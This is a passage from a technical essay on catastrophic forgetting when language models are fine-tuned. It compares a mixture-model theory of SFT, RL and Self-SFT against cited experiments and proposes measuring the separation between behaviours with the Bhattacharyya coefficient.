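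The simulation also predicts that RL forgets more as the new behaviour gets further from anything the model already does. The evidence from language models is indirect. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, GRPO learned much less than SFT on medical images. This may be because a distant mode is hard to reach, but it doesn't show extra forgetting. A direct test would rank tasks by the model's starting success rate, train on each with RL, and compare how much performance on old tasks drops for the same gain on the new one.

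### Training reaches the optimum

Mass forgetting describes training run to convergence, but real runs usually stop after a few passes through the data. Stopping early would be a minor problem if the model correctly described the course of training, with the weight on the old behaviour falling steadily towards zero.

When only the weight can change, the share of new responses is $1-\beta$, so two runs with the same gain must have lost the same amount of old weight. The learning rate affects only how fast the weight changes. Joshi and colleagues' runs on Llama 8B contradict both predictions. The gentler SFT run learned more of MMLU than the original but forgot nothing on average. Joshi and colleagues also report that severe forgetting begins early in training, so fewer passes through the data would not prevent it.

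In the mixture model, more training on new data can only lower the old weight. But Palit and colleagues saw a model recover some old facts while training only on new ones, and recovery can also happen during SFT in Liang and colleagues' style model.

### SFT sees only new data

Many fine-tuning datasets contain no deliberate examples of old behaviour. The mixture model predicts that SFT on such data eventually removes the old mode. However, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen 7B with plain SFT on science, then tool use, then bar exam questions, and found no severe forgetting at any stage.

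One reason may be that new data always contain some old behaviour. An answer to a chemistry question, for example, also follows instructions, uses ordinary grammar and may include some arithmetic. In the mixture model, this old behaviour would be a hidden fraction $\lambda$ of the new data. The fraction would be larger in responses from a model related to the one being fine-tuned, which is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that solutions from a larger Qwen model harmed Qwen less than they harmed Gemma.

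Self-SFT is the extreme case, since all its data come from the starting model. The average responsibility of the old component then equals $\beta$, so the two terms in the equation for the old weight cancel and the weight does not change. Discarding wrong answers changes the weight only if old and new responses pass the filter at different rates.

The mixture model therefore gives little reason to expect severe forgetting from Self-SFT. Chen and colleagues found heavy forgetting after Self-SFT on MMLU, which must come from something the mixture model leaves out, such as shared weights, large steps or the small number of responses per prompt.

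### Measuring the distance between behaviours

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan derive the exponential dependence on separation but don't test it on a language model. Chen and colleagues vary the distance between modes only in their simulation.

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) measures overlap differently, in networks built from adjustable functions of one variable. For each function, the researchers find the set of inputs on which it is active in both tasks. They define the overlap as the size of the largest such set and use it to bound forgetting. This works because each function can be active on only a small range of inputs. A dense language model uses nearly all its weights on every prompt, so the same measure would hardly distinguish one pair of behaviours from another.

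In Liang and colleagues' style model, the relevant similarity is between prompts. The guaranteed error on the old task grows as its average prompt points further in the direction of the new task's average prompt.

Joshi and colleagues' results are weak evidence against separation controlling the damage. When they fine-tuned Qwen 7B on chemistry, changes in most old abilities were strongly correlated across runs. If separation controlled the damage, abilities at different distances from chemistry should lose very different amounts, since the overlap between modes in the mixture model is 12 times as large at a separation of 4 as at 6. But correlated abilities can still lose different amounts, and the runs varied in learning rate, which affects every ability.

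A proper test needs an estimate of separation for real responses. The Bhattacharyya coefficient can be written as an average over old responses, which a researcher can sample:

$$\mathrm{BC} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}}\right], \qquad \delta_{\text{eff}} = \sqrt{-8\log \mathrm{BC}}.$$

The second formula converts the overlap into the separation between two bell curves that overlap by the same amount. A researcher could use the starting model as $p_{\text{old}}$ and a copy trained on the new behaviour as $p_{\text{new}}$, then score the starting model's responses under both.

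The theory is hard to apply to long responses. If two behaviours have a coefficient of 0.99 at every token, $\delta_{\text{eff}}$ is 2.8 for responses of 100 tokens and 6.3 for responses of 500. By this measure, almost any two ways of writing a long response are far apart, and the theory would predict very little drift between them. The coefficient for the whole response also becomes hard to estimate. At 500 tokens it is about 0.0066, and estimating it to within 10% by simple sampling would take over two million responses.

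Short answers are therefore the place to start. The researcher would choose several old behaviours at different distances from the new one, train with identical settings, and sample many responses to each old prompt. Sorting the responses into old and new kinds would show how much weight had moved, and comparing the old kind before and after training would show how far it had drifted. If the theory holds, the logarithm of the drift should fall roughly linearly as $\delta_{\text{eff}}^2$ grows, with prompt similarity held constant.

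### The case for a minimal model

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call their setting "intentionally minimal". Their model can represent both behaviours perfectly, so any forgetting must come from the training objective, not a lack of capacity. They leave richer kinds of behaviour in large generative models to future work. Chen and colleagues offer their simulation as intuition and say the role of on-policy data still needs a theoretical explanation. They also note that they tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters.

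The defence supports the claim that a model can forget even when it has enough capacity for both old and new behaviours. It gives weaker support to claims that old behaviours are protected, because proving that the old component stays still when it has its own parameters does not show that it would do so in a network where it shares them with the new component.

The mixture model leaves out prompts, which makes its setting harsher than a language model's because a single distribution has to hold every behaviour. With prompts, a model could learn the new behaviour perfectly on new prompts and keep the old one everywhere else. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan still describe the setting of their result on mass forgetting as favourable, since the model starts with both components correct.

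A more useful minimal model would include prompts and let the behaviours share parameters. The style model from Liang and colleagues does both and is still simple enough for exact proofs. They suggest extending it to nonlinear networks, longer responses and rules that change between tasks.
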